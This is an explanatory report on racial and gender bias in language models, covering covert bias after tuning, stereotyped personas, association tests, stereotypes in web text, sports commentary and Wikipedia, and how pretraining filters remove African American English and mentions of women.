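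The tuned model seemed to give stereotyped answers because it treated the ambiguous words "black" and "white" as colours. When the prompt made clear that the words were colours, the model gave stereotyped answers 93.6% of the time, about the same as for the words alone. When the researchers replaced the words with names that Americans associate with each race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure was 38.5%, a slight lean in the opposite direction.

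Sun and colleagues propose that tuning teaches a model to avoid stereotypes when it detects that race is involved, but also makes it less likely to treat ambiguous words as racial. When it doesn't treat them as racial, its safeguards don't activate. They compare this to people who never mention race so that they won't seem prejudiced, and who can then overlook unfair treatment.

### Evidence from inside the model

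A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each layer it represents every word as a long list of numbers, called activations, which reflect the word's context. To find out whether the activations for "black" and "white" represented race or colour, Sun and colleagues used a technique called activation patching on the smaller Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters:

1. Run the model on a word-association prompt and save its activations for "black" and "white".
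2. Give it a new prompt asking whether a blank refers to race or color, and record the probability of each answer.
3. Run the new prompt again, replacing the activations for the blank with the saved ones.
4. Measure how much the probability of each answer changes, and average the changes over all the layers.

The researchers subtracted the change for "race" from the change for "color". A positive score means the activations represent colour more than race, and a negative score means the reverse.

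| Words in the association prompt | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| The same words, clearly as colours | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| Names associated with a race | −0.04 | −0.35 |

For ambiguous words, the base model's activations represented the colour and racial meanings about equally. In the tuned model, the activations for these words looked just like those for colours, while names produced a strong racial meaning. The tuned model could therefore represent race, but didn't do so when the context was unclear. A second method, which has a model describe its own activations in words, gave a similar result. The tuned model produced 74.4% fewer descriptions involving race than the base model.

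If missing the racial meaning causes the bias, restoring that meaning should reduce it. The researchers tested this in two ways on the tuned 8-billion-parameter model, which initially gave stereotyped answers to 97.3% of the covert prompts. One way was to take activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and insert them while the model processed the association prompts, which reduced the figure to 71.2%. Inserting them worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18 of 32.

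They also trained the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white received an answer about race. Changing only the first 20 layers reduced the stereotyped answers to 42.3%, compared with 58.7% for changing only the last 12. The training reduced overt bias too. Changing all the layers nearly eliminated it, but the model then failed to properly answer 16.8% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% when only the early layers changed.

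These experiments support part of the explanation by showing that the model's interpretation of the word affects its answer. However, the training examples taught more than the word's meaning. One answer described how employers treat Black and White employees differently, so the model may have learned to discuss discrimination whenever those words appeared. Inserting activations avoids this problem, but it removed only a little over half of the bias, and the result, 71.2%, is still well above the unbiased 50%.

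A more serious difficulty is that the smaller model didn't show the pattern that needed explaining. Even after tuning, it gave stereotyped answers to 61.1% of the overt prompts, compared with 8.1% for the larger model. Its safeguards hardly worked when race was explicit, so a failure to trigger them can't explain much of its covert bias. The researchers also didn't observe safeguards switching on or off in either model. The proposed mechanism may be right for the larger Llama 3, but they didn't examine that model's internals in the same detail.

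It is also debatable whether pairing the colour black with "horrible" is racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if people could plausibly take it as racial, whatever the intention. A critic could reply that English has long used "black" for gloomy or frightening things, and that the larger model didn't associate Black people's names with negative words. The dialect experiments avoid this problem because they don't depend on the words "black" and "white".

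### Praise that still stereotypes

Overt answers can contain stereotypes even when everything in them is favourable. Companies and researchers increasingly use chatbots to generate personas, which are descriptions of imaginary people that stand in for real users or survey respondents. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such personas with real people's accounts of themselves. The researchers, at Pennsylvania State University, asked 126 Americans six open questions about topics such as their average day, values and skills. They then described each person to three models at four levels of detail, from race alone to a full profile with age, gender and occupation, and had the models answer the same questions. This produced 1,512 personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5, the last of them in May 2025.

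The people in the study mostly wrote about work, family and everyday life, and used similar words whatever their race. The models' personas for minority groups were full of words such as "heritage", "vibrant" and "resilience". "Atlanta" was one of the most distinctive words for Black personas, and "abuela" (grandmother) for Hispanic ones. These patterns persisted when the model had a full profile. Penn State's summary of the study, *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, describes a persona of a 50-year-old African American woman that brought up gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these, but seldom all of them.

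The language was also unusually positive. On one automatic measure of sentiment, the Hispanic personas averaged 0.81, while the answers from Hispanic participants averaged 0.48. The researchers call this "benevolent bias", which means stereotyping people in polite or flattering terms that filters looking for insults will miss. Calling every Black woman resilient is a compliment, but it presumes a life of hardship and ignores how Black women differ from one another. The study's other categories of harm are ordinary stereotyping, exoticism (presenting minorities as foreign or unusual) and erasure (leaving out the details that make a person an individual).

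The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because a prompt such as "You are a 32-year-old Black woman" draws attention to race, whereas the survey just asked people to describe themselves. Some participants might have said more about race if the question had mentioned it. The comparison between groups is stronger, because the White personas came from the same kind of prompt. Those personas contained fewer distinctive words, mostly neutral ones such as "town" and "hiking".

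Other studies of personas have had mixed results. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten AI-generated personas with ten written by people who had little experience of writing personas. Readers found the AI-generated ones clearer and more informative, but also more positive and more stereotypical. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sethi and others that found no significant linguistic bias in generated personas.

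### Whether association tests predict behaviour

The main objection to word-association tests is that hardly anyone asks a chatbot to write "Julia" or "Ben" after a list of words. The task also requires the chatbot to choose between two groups when a sensible person might say neither fits. A high score could therefore reflect a pattern in the language that seldom affects the help users receive.

To test this, Bai and colleagues asked the models to make decisions. In one task, the model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In another, it matched a Black and a White candidate to jobs as a secretary and an executive. The models made stereotyped choices more than half the time for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although the bias was weaker than in the word tests. Some models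 refused to answer, but refusals made up only about 20% of replies.

The researchers also had GPT-4 do both tasks in one prompt, to test whether stronger associations went with more biased decisions. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 made such a decision half the time, one with a score of 1 would do so 73% of the time.

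This is evidence of a link, but it probably overstates how well the test predicts ordinary behaviour. A model that has just written "Julia" after "wedding" still has those words in its context when it assigns the workshops, which could influence its choice. The decisions also closely resembled the word tests, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. In one, the model chose which of two preschoolers, one Black and one White, should draw the word "painful" and which should draw "joyful".

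Decisions about one person at a time showed less bias. GPT-4 approved of women studying science 91% of the time, not far below the 100% for humanities. This matches the name audits, in which most newer models showed no detectable preference for White applicants or a small preference for Black ones. However, a test that considers each person alone could miss bias that appears when a user asks a chatbot to divide roles among several people, which involves comparing them.

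Psychologists have similarly argued for decades about how well the human test predicts what people do, and the evidence is mixed. Bai and colleagues recommend their version as an early warning of where to look for biased decisions. They don't think the ideal score is necessarily zero, because a model needs some knowledge of stereotypes to detect them in people's writing.

The objection applies less to the dialect findings, since people do write to chatbots in African American English. But these findings still come from predictions about strangers who wrote tweets, not from conversations. A more direct test would be to send a chatbot the same everyday requests in both dialects, such as a question about a medical symptom or a draft job application, and compare the quality of the help.

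## What web text teaches models about gender, race, science and sport

A language model starts as random numbers, so whatever it associates with women, Black footballers or physicists comes from its training. Most of that training is predicting text from the web. Researchers therefore look for the source of a model's stereotypes in what people write about these groups.

### From counting words to expecting them

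During pretraining, the training software penalizes each prediction based on the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so a confident wrong guess gets a large penalty.

Suppose that in a set of sentences about engineers, the next word is "he" 80 times and "she" 5 times. A model that gives each word a 50% chance has an average penalty of 1, using logarithms to base 2. If it gives "he" 94% and "she" 6%, as in the text, the penalty falls to 0.32, the lowest possible. Giving "he" 99% raises it to 0.40. Training therefore pushes the model to give "he" a probability close to its share in the text, whether or not the text is fair to women. The answers can still be more lopsided than the text, because a chatbot that always picks the most likely word would write "he" every time.

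Raw counts don't show whether "he" has a special link with engineers, because "he" may be more common than "she" on every subject. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x) is the share of passages that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance. That frequency doubles with each point above 0 and halves with each point below.

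In an invented collection of a million passages, "engineer" appears in 1,000, "she" in 20,000 and "he" in 40,000. If "engineer" and "she" were unrelated, they would appear together in 1,000 × 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 20 passages.

| Pair | Passages expected by chance | Actual passages | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Engineer" and "she" | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | −2 |
| "Engineer" and "he" | 40 | 80 | 2 | +1 |

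"Engineer" appears with "he" 16 times as often as with "she". "He" is twice as common overall, which accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 8 comes from the stronger link between "he" and "engineer" (the PMI scores for the two pairs differ by 3, and 2³ is 8). PMI removes the factor of 2, but next-word prediction doesn't, so a model trained on these passages would learn both factors. When counts are low, small changes can shift PMI a lot. Five more passages with "engineer" and "she" would raise that pair's score from −2 to −1.

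Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested whether PMI predicts a model's stereotypes. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". For each pair, they took the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy" in a sample of the model's training text and subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent". Two words counted as together if they were within 40 words of each other. They then compared this difference with the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence.

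In two small open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, the preference tended to be stronger where the text had a stronger stereotyped association. This correlation held after the researchers allowed for sentence length and word frequency. It was absent before training and appeared early in pretraining. This is good evidence that models pick up stereotypes from word patterns, but not proof, because the researchers didn't change the patterns and retrain the models.

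Models also combine the gender associations of different words. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) examined how four downloadable models represent 470 first names in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. They compared the models' activations for pairs such as "she" and "he" to find a line running from male to female, then measured where each name fell on it. The positions broadly matched American records of how many women and men have each name. But a name moved towards the female end when the text mentioned a nurse, and towards the male end when it mentioned a comedian.

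Names also affected how well the models identified occupations. When the researchers swapped the names in biographies and asked for the person's occupation, the models did better if the name matched the gender of most people in that job. A name's position on the line only loosely predicted these mistakes, so it would be a poor test for bias.

### Numbers, coverage and wording

Text can link engineers with men because most engineers are men, because writers cover a larger share of the men, or because they describe men and women differently. Suppose the invented passages come from a country with 800 male and 200 female engineers, and each passage is about a different one. If writers covered men and women at the same rate, the ratio of men to women in the text would be 4 to 1. But they covered 80 of the men (10%) and only 5 of the women (2.5%). That rate is four times as high for men, so the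 ratio in the text is 16 to 1.

This count doesn't measure differences in wording. If every passage about a woman mentioned her children and no passage about a man did, the numbers of "he" and "she" wouldn't change, but a model would learn to mention children when writing about women engineers. Adding more articles about women would make up for the lack of coverage, but it wouldn't correct the difference in wording if the new articles were written in the same way.

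### What commentators praise in footballers

Research on sport mostly concerns the wording that commentators, journalists and fans use. It shows bias in people, not in models, and the studies below didn't measure how much of this language ends up in training data. Some of it is certainly on the web, since fans post their comments there and YouTube automatically captions many match videos.

The best-known study of football, from 2020, was by RunRepeat, a running-shoe review company, working with the Professional Footballers' Association, the players' union. They took 15 minutes of commentary from each of 80 matches in the top English, Spanish, Italian and French leagues (McLoughlin, 2023, *Racial Bias in Football Commentary (Study)*). The commentators all spoke English and worked for British, American or Canadian outlets, according to the World Economic Forum's *Football commentary has a racial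 bias problem, a new study says*. RunRepeat sorted more than 2,000 remarks by subject and by the player's skin tone, which it took from the video game *Football Manager 2020*.

| Remarks | Players with darker skin | Players with lighter skin |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 713 | 1,361 |
| Strength | 31 | 9 |
| Speed | 53 | 30 |
| Praise for intelligence | 24 | 77 |
| Criticism of intelligence | 10 | 11 |

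Because lighter-skinned players received almost twice as many remarks in total, RunRepeat scaled up the numbers for darker-skinned players before comparing the two groups. After this adjustment, commentators mentioned the strength of darker-skinned players 6.6 times as often as that of lighter-skinned players, and their speed 3.4 times as often. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The report's finding that 63% of criticism for lack of intelligence was aimed at darker-skinned players is much weaker, because it rests on only 21 remarks and such a split could easily happen by chance.

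A study of the 2018 men's World Cup had similar results. Campbell and Louis Bebb classified 281 remarks praising Black players and 448 praising White players in 20 matches on the BBC and ITV (Campbell, 2021, *Racism in football*).

| Praise for | Black players | White players |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attributes | 69.8% | 18.3% |
| Learned attributes | 10.3% | 47.9% |
| Natural attributes | 10.7% | 8.6% |
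| Character | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Cognitive attributes | 4.0% | 11.4% |

Campbell argues that the commentators were more likely to notice power and pace in Black players, and were not simply reporting what they saw. The percentages alone can't establish this, because the Black and White players may have tended to play in different positions.

RunRepeat tried to answer this objection by counting factual remarks about events in the match, such as a good pass. After scaling, darker-skinned players received 47% of the praise and half of the criticism in this category. McLoughlin takes this to mean that both groups were doing similar things on the pitch. But a winger and a central defender could get equal numbers of factual remarks for different actions, so the check doesn't rule out an effect of position.

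Studies of football commentary do not all find the same pattern. *Racial Biases in Social Media Discussions About Soccer Players* cites one study of a Spanish television programme that found the usual pattern for physical attributes reversed, and another that found no such bias in how Dutch commentators described their own national team.

### Comparing players in the same position

In American football, race and position are linked, so words that describe a position can be mistaken for racial bias. *Investigating Sports Commentator Bias within a Large Corpus of American Football Broadcasts* presents FOOTBALL, a collection of 267,778 player mentions from the captions of 1,455 games played between 1960 and 2019. Only about 5% of running backs, who carry the ball, are White. The word "strong" often appeared near the names of defensive backs, many of whom are not White, but this was partly because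 one of their positions is called "strong safety". A program that counted words near names would record this as a racial stereotype.

The researchers used a statistical model to try to separate the effects of race and position on each word, but it couldn't do so reliably. They then compared only quarterbacks, who direct the attack. The positive words most typical of White quarterbacks included "cool" and "smart", while those for other quarterbacks included "athletic" and "speed". However, "brilliant" and "awareness" were also typical of quarterbacks who were not White. The comparison did not account for how well each quarterback played, and there were too few positive and negative words to repeat it for other positions.

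Commentators also named players differently by race. They used only the last name in 20% of mentions of White quarterbacks and 7.5% of mentions of other quarterbacks. The difference was in the same direction for the three other attacking positions the researchers checked, though only about two percentage points for tight ends. A model can therefore learn racial patterns from commentary even when the words contain no praise or criticism.

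The social media study covers 204,217 Reddit comments and 647,262 tweets about men in the English Premier League from 2017 to 2021. For a closer comparison, the researchers matched 100 Black players with 100 White players in the same positions and of similar age, height, build, popularity and market value.

On Reddit, 2.6% of comments about the Black players mentioned physical attributes, compared with 2.0% for the White players. On Twitter, the figures were 2.5% and 2.0%. The combined result was statistically significant, but the gap is far smaller than in the commentary studies. Matching may explain part of why it is smaller, and fans may talk differently from commentators. These percentages are also shares of all comments, while Campbell's are shares of praise.

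A separate analysis of all the players, adjusting for similar factors, found no significant link between race and comments on physical attributes. It found that comments about White players were slightly less toxic, but this difference was not significant among the matched pairs. Neither analysis found a significant difference in how positive the comments were. The safest conclusion is that fans mention Black players' bodies somewhat more often, even when the players are similar, but don't praise or criticise Black and White players much differently overall.

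### Questions for tennis players

Tennis allows a fairer comparison of men and women than most sports because both play at the same major tournaments and get similar amounts of broadcast coverage there. *Tie-breaker* (Fu, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2016) studied 81,906 questions and remarks that journalists put to 167 women and 191 men after matches between 2000 and 2015.

They used a simple language model as a measuring tool. They trained it on written play-by-play commentary, with equal numbers of men's and women's matches, so that it learned to expect the language of the game. They then calculated how surprising it found each question, a measure known as perplexity. If the model gives a question of N words a probability of P, then:

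perplexity = (1 ÷ P)^(1/N)

A perplexity of 100 means the model's prediction of each word was as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words. Perplexity was low for the question "What about your serve, Rafa?" and high for "Who designed your clothes today?"

Questions to men were closer to the language of the game, and a few stars who gave many interviews did not fully explain this. The gap was larger for unusual questions. Questions to women were also less related to the game when the player ranked outside the top ten, while ranking made no significant difference for men. Words such as "nervous", "friends" and "mom" were more typical of questions to women, and "clay", "volley" and "history" of questions to men.

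The transcripts don't record which journalist asked each question. If different journalists covered the men's and women's matches, their personal habits could explain some of the gap. The result also may not apply to other sports. Fu and colleagues cite an analysis of online basketball articles that found more discussion of men's appearance and personal lives than of women's.

### Who gets a Wikipedia biography

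Research on text about scientists has focused on whom it covers, especially on Wikipedia. *Survival of the Notable* (2024) cites an earlier count in which 18.51% of English Wikipedia biographies were about women. By mid-2024 the share was about 20%. The imbalance does not by itself show that Wikipedia's editors are biased, because for most of history women had little access to the positions that make people famous. Among people born in the 17th and 18th centuries, only 5 to 10% of the available biographies are about women.

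A better test compares men and women with similar achievements. *Female scholars need to achieve more for equal public recognition* (2019) did this in physics, economics and philosophy, using measures of publishing records. Men were more likely to have a Wikipedia page than women with similar records, and their advantage was about the same in all three fields. The lower number of women in physics can't explain this, since the comparison is between individuals. If women get fewer citations than their work deserves, a woman with the same record as a man would have done better work, so the true gap is even larger.

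The study did not establish the cause. It mentions that few Wikipedia editors are women, and *Survival of the Notable* suggests that editors may unintentionally set a higher standard of notability for women. Such a standard would matter most for people who are not well known. According to *Gender Gap Through Time and Space* (2015), an earlier comparison found that Wikipedia had more biographies of women than the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* because it was much larger, but was less balanced by gender in whom it left out, particularly among lesser-known people.

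Like the research on sport, these studies show bias in what people write. They may help explain why chatbots recognised women physicists less well than men in the test by Liu, Elekes and colleagues, since a model is likely to learn less about a scientist who has no page. However, none of them has traced a gap in what a model has learned to missing biographies. They also count pages without examining the wording, so they can't show whether Wikipedia describes women scientists differently from men.

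### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo-7B

To connect a bias in text with a bias in a model, researchers need to see the model's training text, which most companies keep secret. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both its OLMo models and their training text. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) traces bias about 220 occupations from the training text to the model. The original OLMo-7B was trained on 2.46 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from a collection called Dolma. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2026, but the model dates from 2024 and is now outdated.

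The researchers first sampled 100,000 Dolma documents for each occupation and counted male and female words, such as "he" and "daughter", in sentences that mentioned it. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%. Engineering and architecture occupations averaged 31 percentage points from an even split, or about 19% female words. The sciences averaged 24 points from an even split, and healthcare support only 1.

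Women made up a smaller share of most occupations in Dolma than in American employment statistics, so the actual share of women in these jobs explains only part of the imbalance. Uneven coverage could explain some of the rest, as could old texts from times when fewer women had these jobs and the habit of using "he" for a person of unknown gender. Counting the gendered words in a sentence also picks up people other than the worker, so "The nurse told him to rest" links "nurse" with a man.

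In the second step, the researchers had the model write about each occupation. They gave the base model 23 openings, such as "On a typical day, the engineer", and gave two tuned versions similar requests as instructions. With four settings for choosing words and 50 repeats, they generated more than three million texts from the three models. The table shows how many percentage points the share of women in these texts was above or below their share in Dolma.

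| Occupations | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |
| Engineering and architecture | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Arts, sport and media | −6.8 | +13.4 | +34.5 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Average reported for all occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

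The base model reproduced and strengthened the pattern in its training text. Occupations with fewer women in Dolma also tended to have fewer in the model's writing, where the average share of women was 8.5 points lower than in Dolma. Changing the word-selection settings or the type of opening made little difference. Of the 22 occupation groups, only cleaning had a higher share of women in the model's writing than in Dolma.

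The link between the text and the model is convincing, but the amplification is less certain. The paper describes counting individual words in Dolma, but for the model's writing, the researchers discarded any text that mentioned both genders and classified the rest as male or female. This difference alone could make the bias look amplified. Suppose 70 sentences contain one male word, 10 contain one female word, and 20 contain one of each. Female words make up 25% of the gendered words (30 of 120). Leaving out the 20 mixed sentences and classifying the rest halves the female share to 12.5% (10 of 80).

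The tuned versions wrote about women much more often, especially in science and engineering. The increase was smallest in jobs such as construction and repair, so the stereotype of a "man's job" remained. The size of these changes is uncertain because the paper's figures don't fully agree. For engineering after supervised fine-tuning, one set of figures implies about 40% women and another about half.

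Word counts explain the tuned versions less well than the base model. The supervised fine-tuning examples still had more male words than female ones, by 61% to 39%, but they were more balanced than Dolma. In the DPO data, both the preferred and rejected answers mentioned more men than women, but the imbalance was greater in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this difference pushed the model towards women, which could happen even though both sets favoured men.

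The gender associations of OLMo 3, a newer model in the same family, match the word counts in its training data even less closely. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) found that OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples linked most of the 15 occupations they studied with men, yet the tuned model assumed that workers were women more often than the base model did. Female words outnumbered male words by 7.7% across all the examples, but the researchers consider this surplus too small to explain the change.

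## Filtering text before training

Developers can try to keep models from learning stereotypes by removing the worst web text before training. They already discard a great deal of text, mainly to get rid of spam, pornography and abuse. C4, a collection Google researchers built from an April 2019 web crawl, kept only 156 billion of the crawl's 1.4 trillion English tokens, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). But filters can also remove text by and about people targeted by abuse, and they do little about gaps in coverage, such as the shortage of text about women scientists.

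### How the filters work

The simplest data filter is a block list of words. A program discards every page or sentence that contains one of them, so it removes biology lessons that mention "sex" along with pornography. C4's list came from the picture agency Shutterstock, which wanted to keep offensive words out of its search suggestions. Other block lists contain web addresses. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used one that schools use to control internet access. Its roughly 3.7 million adult entries include some social networks.

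A toxicity classifier is a small model trained on comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. It gives each sentence or page a score, and developers discard anything above a threshold. Because it weighs many words together, it can let an innocent use of "sex" through. It also learns the labellers' mistakes, such as taking an unfamiliar dialect for rudeness.

A quality classifier compares a page with text that developers consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish Wikipedia articles, books and pages recommended on Reddit from ordinary web pages, then discarded pages too unlike the good examples. Some developers instead calculate a page's perplexity under a simple model trained on Wikipedia, or have a language model rate pages for educational value. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives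 the definition of quality as an example of how developers' values enter a model.

All these filters check one page at a time, and none counts who appears on it. A polite history of physics that mentions only men passes because it contains no forbidden words, gets a low toxicity score and reads like an encyclopaedia. A match report that calls a Black footballer powerful also passes, because the remark is a compliment and the stereotype shows only when many reports are compared.

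Companies seldom say which filters they use. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that some, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not describe any filtering for harmful text. Researchers therefore study filters and datasets that anyone can download, and the leading chatbots of 2026 may be built with different ones.

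### What the C4 block list removed

Dodge and colleagues used software that guesses a page's dialect to compare C4 with a copy made without the block list. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% of pages in English associated with White Americans. The result is old and covers one list applied to one crawl.

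Much of what the list removed was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Of the identities the researchers checked, sexual orientations were most strongly linked to removal, and some of the removed pages discussed same-sex marriage.

The block list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues advise against using block lists.

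However, the list can't explain most of the shortage of African American English. The dialect made up 0.07% of the pages in C4, and restoring the 42% lost to the list would raise that only to about 0.11%.

### African American English in twelve collections

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same software to search 12 open collections for the dialect. The table shows some of the results.

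| Collection | Pages labelled African American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 has relatively little filtering, while FineWeb-Edu keeps only highly educational pages. The researchers say the dialect is underrepresented compared with the American population. This comparison is rough, because many Black Americans don't speak the dialect and those who do may write differently. Still, even the highest share is less than one page in 500.

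The true shares may be even smaller. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics checked 1,054 of the texts from C4. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the software had labelled as dialect with 50 to 60% confidence, but in only 23% of those it had labelled with at least 90% confidence. Many of the texts without them were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne. However, the software can also miss dialect in a page written mostly in standard English.

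Even the genuine examples often poorly represented how people speak. About 12% of the C4 pages labelled as African American English shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to come from a person, and others were forum posts or corporate social media posts that imitated the dialect ("Ball out by clicking the link below").

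The annotators also rated 24.5% of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a chatbot to write. These figures are much less reliable, because the annotators agreed on stereotypes no more often than chance would predict, and on appropriateness only slightly more often than chance.

The block list also changed the African American English that remained, lowering the frequency of all 17 grammatical features that the researchers measured, but not equally. Omitting "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and became far less common afterwards. Since the use of such features varies by region and class, filtering could affect some speakers more than others.

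A model trained on such text would learn the dialect partly from lyrics, advertising and imitation. This might contribute to the covert stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues found, but Deas and colleagues did not train or test any models. They cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. More natural text might therefore help most by improving chatbots' understanding of the dialect.

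### How sixteen filters scored the dialect

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, including toxicity classifiers, quality classifiers and a program that detects English. They compared the filters' average scores on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 pages in African American English and White mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters favoured mainstream English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia's articles are in mainstream English.

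The test used only pages that the dialect software labelled with at least 80% confidence. In C4, annotators confirmed less than a third of such labels. If RedPajama-v2 contains as many lists of search terms as C4, some of the filters may have been correctly rejecting spam. The average scores also don't show how many pages each filter would remove, which depends on the threshold.

A second test avoided false labels by using known sources of the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcripts of conversations higher than tweets or hip-hop lyrics, and 12 scored tweets higher than lyrics. The filters therefore tended to give the most natural examples the highest scores. But few such transcripts exist online, so the higher scores can't add much natural speech to a collection.

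### Which men and women the filters removed

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on mentions of real people. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 web crawl. They used software to find people's names and match them with Wikidata, a public database that records gender and place of birth. They sorted the people into Western and "post-colonial" men and women. The post-colonial groups also include minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

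The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. The first two filters are block lists, the next three are toxicity classifiers, and the last two are quality classifiers.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
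| FastText | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

Western women lost the largest share of their mentions under four of the five filters for harmful text, and post-colonial women did under the Hatebase list of slurs. With Perspective, the gap amounts to only four or five mentions of Western women per sample. Both quality classifiers removed mentions of men at higher rates than mentions of women. One of them uses as its reference OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for.

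Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically worsen women's underrepresentation. These filters fairly consistently reduce women's share of mentions, but the overall change is tiny. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. The Shutterstock list, which had the largest effect of the five, would lower this to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText classifier would raise it to 24.7%. The scarcity of women in these samples therefore comes almost entirely from the web pages.

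The occupations in the removed sentences suggest why women lost more. Among Western women, the most common was pornographic actor, which wasn't among their five most common occupations in the full samples. The Shutterstock list most often matched sexual words. The loss may therefore have little effect on what a model learns about women in physics or football. The Hatebase list can affect more ordinary biographies, since one of its most frequent matches was "married to".

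The filters also disagreed about what was harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the 2,649 sentences that FastText flagged. The quality classifiers didn't remove much abuse either. The one based on OpenWebText was more likely to keep sentences that another filter had flagged as harmful (69.3%) than sentences overall (55%).

The study covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, which has more men and Westerners. It would miss a sentence about "a Black woman" that gave no name. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) included such general terms as well as names. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the Shutterstock list flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. For transgender people the figure was 76.8%, compared with 48.5% for people described as cisgender. Flagged sentences about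 women and transgender people therefore contained a word on the Shutterstock list more often, but these percentages are not the shares of web text that the list would remove.

### Removing abuse without removing people

A filter that reacts to mentions of women will remove both pages that insult women and pages on which women describe those insults. Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and weigh the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged, including one that explained how doctors examine warts. This rate probably doesn't apply to flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

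Developers could use more accurate filters and check them on different groups before use. Dolma's developers, for example, tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. But even a perfect toxicity filter would remove only abusive text, which may not reduce stereotypes.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested filtering on small models trained on about 100 million words. They measured bias as the percentage of test items on which a model preferred a stereotyped sentence or word to one that contradicted the stereotype, so 50% means no preference. About 3.4% of the sentences in the training text were toxic or hateful. Removing them reduced bias significantly and slightly lowered scores on grammar and general knowledge. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered those scores by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much, so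 the toxic content itself must have contributed to the bias.

The researchers also had Llama 3.3 rewrite the toxic sentences politely, which would keep the people in the text. This reduced the bias surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have introduced Llama's own biases.

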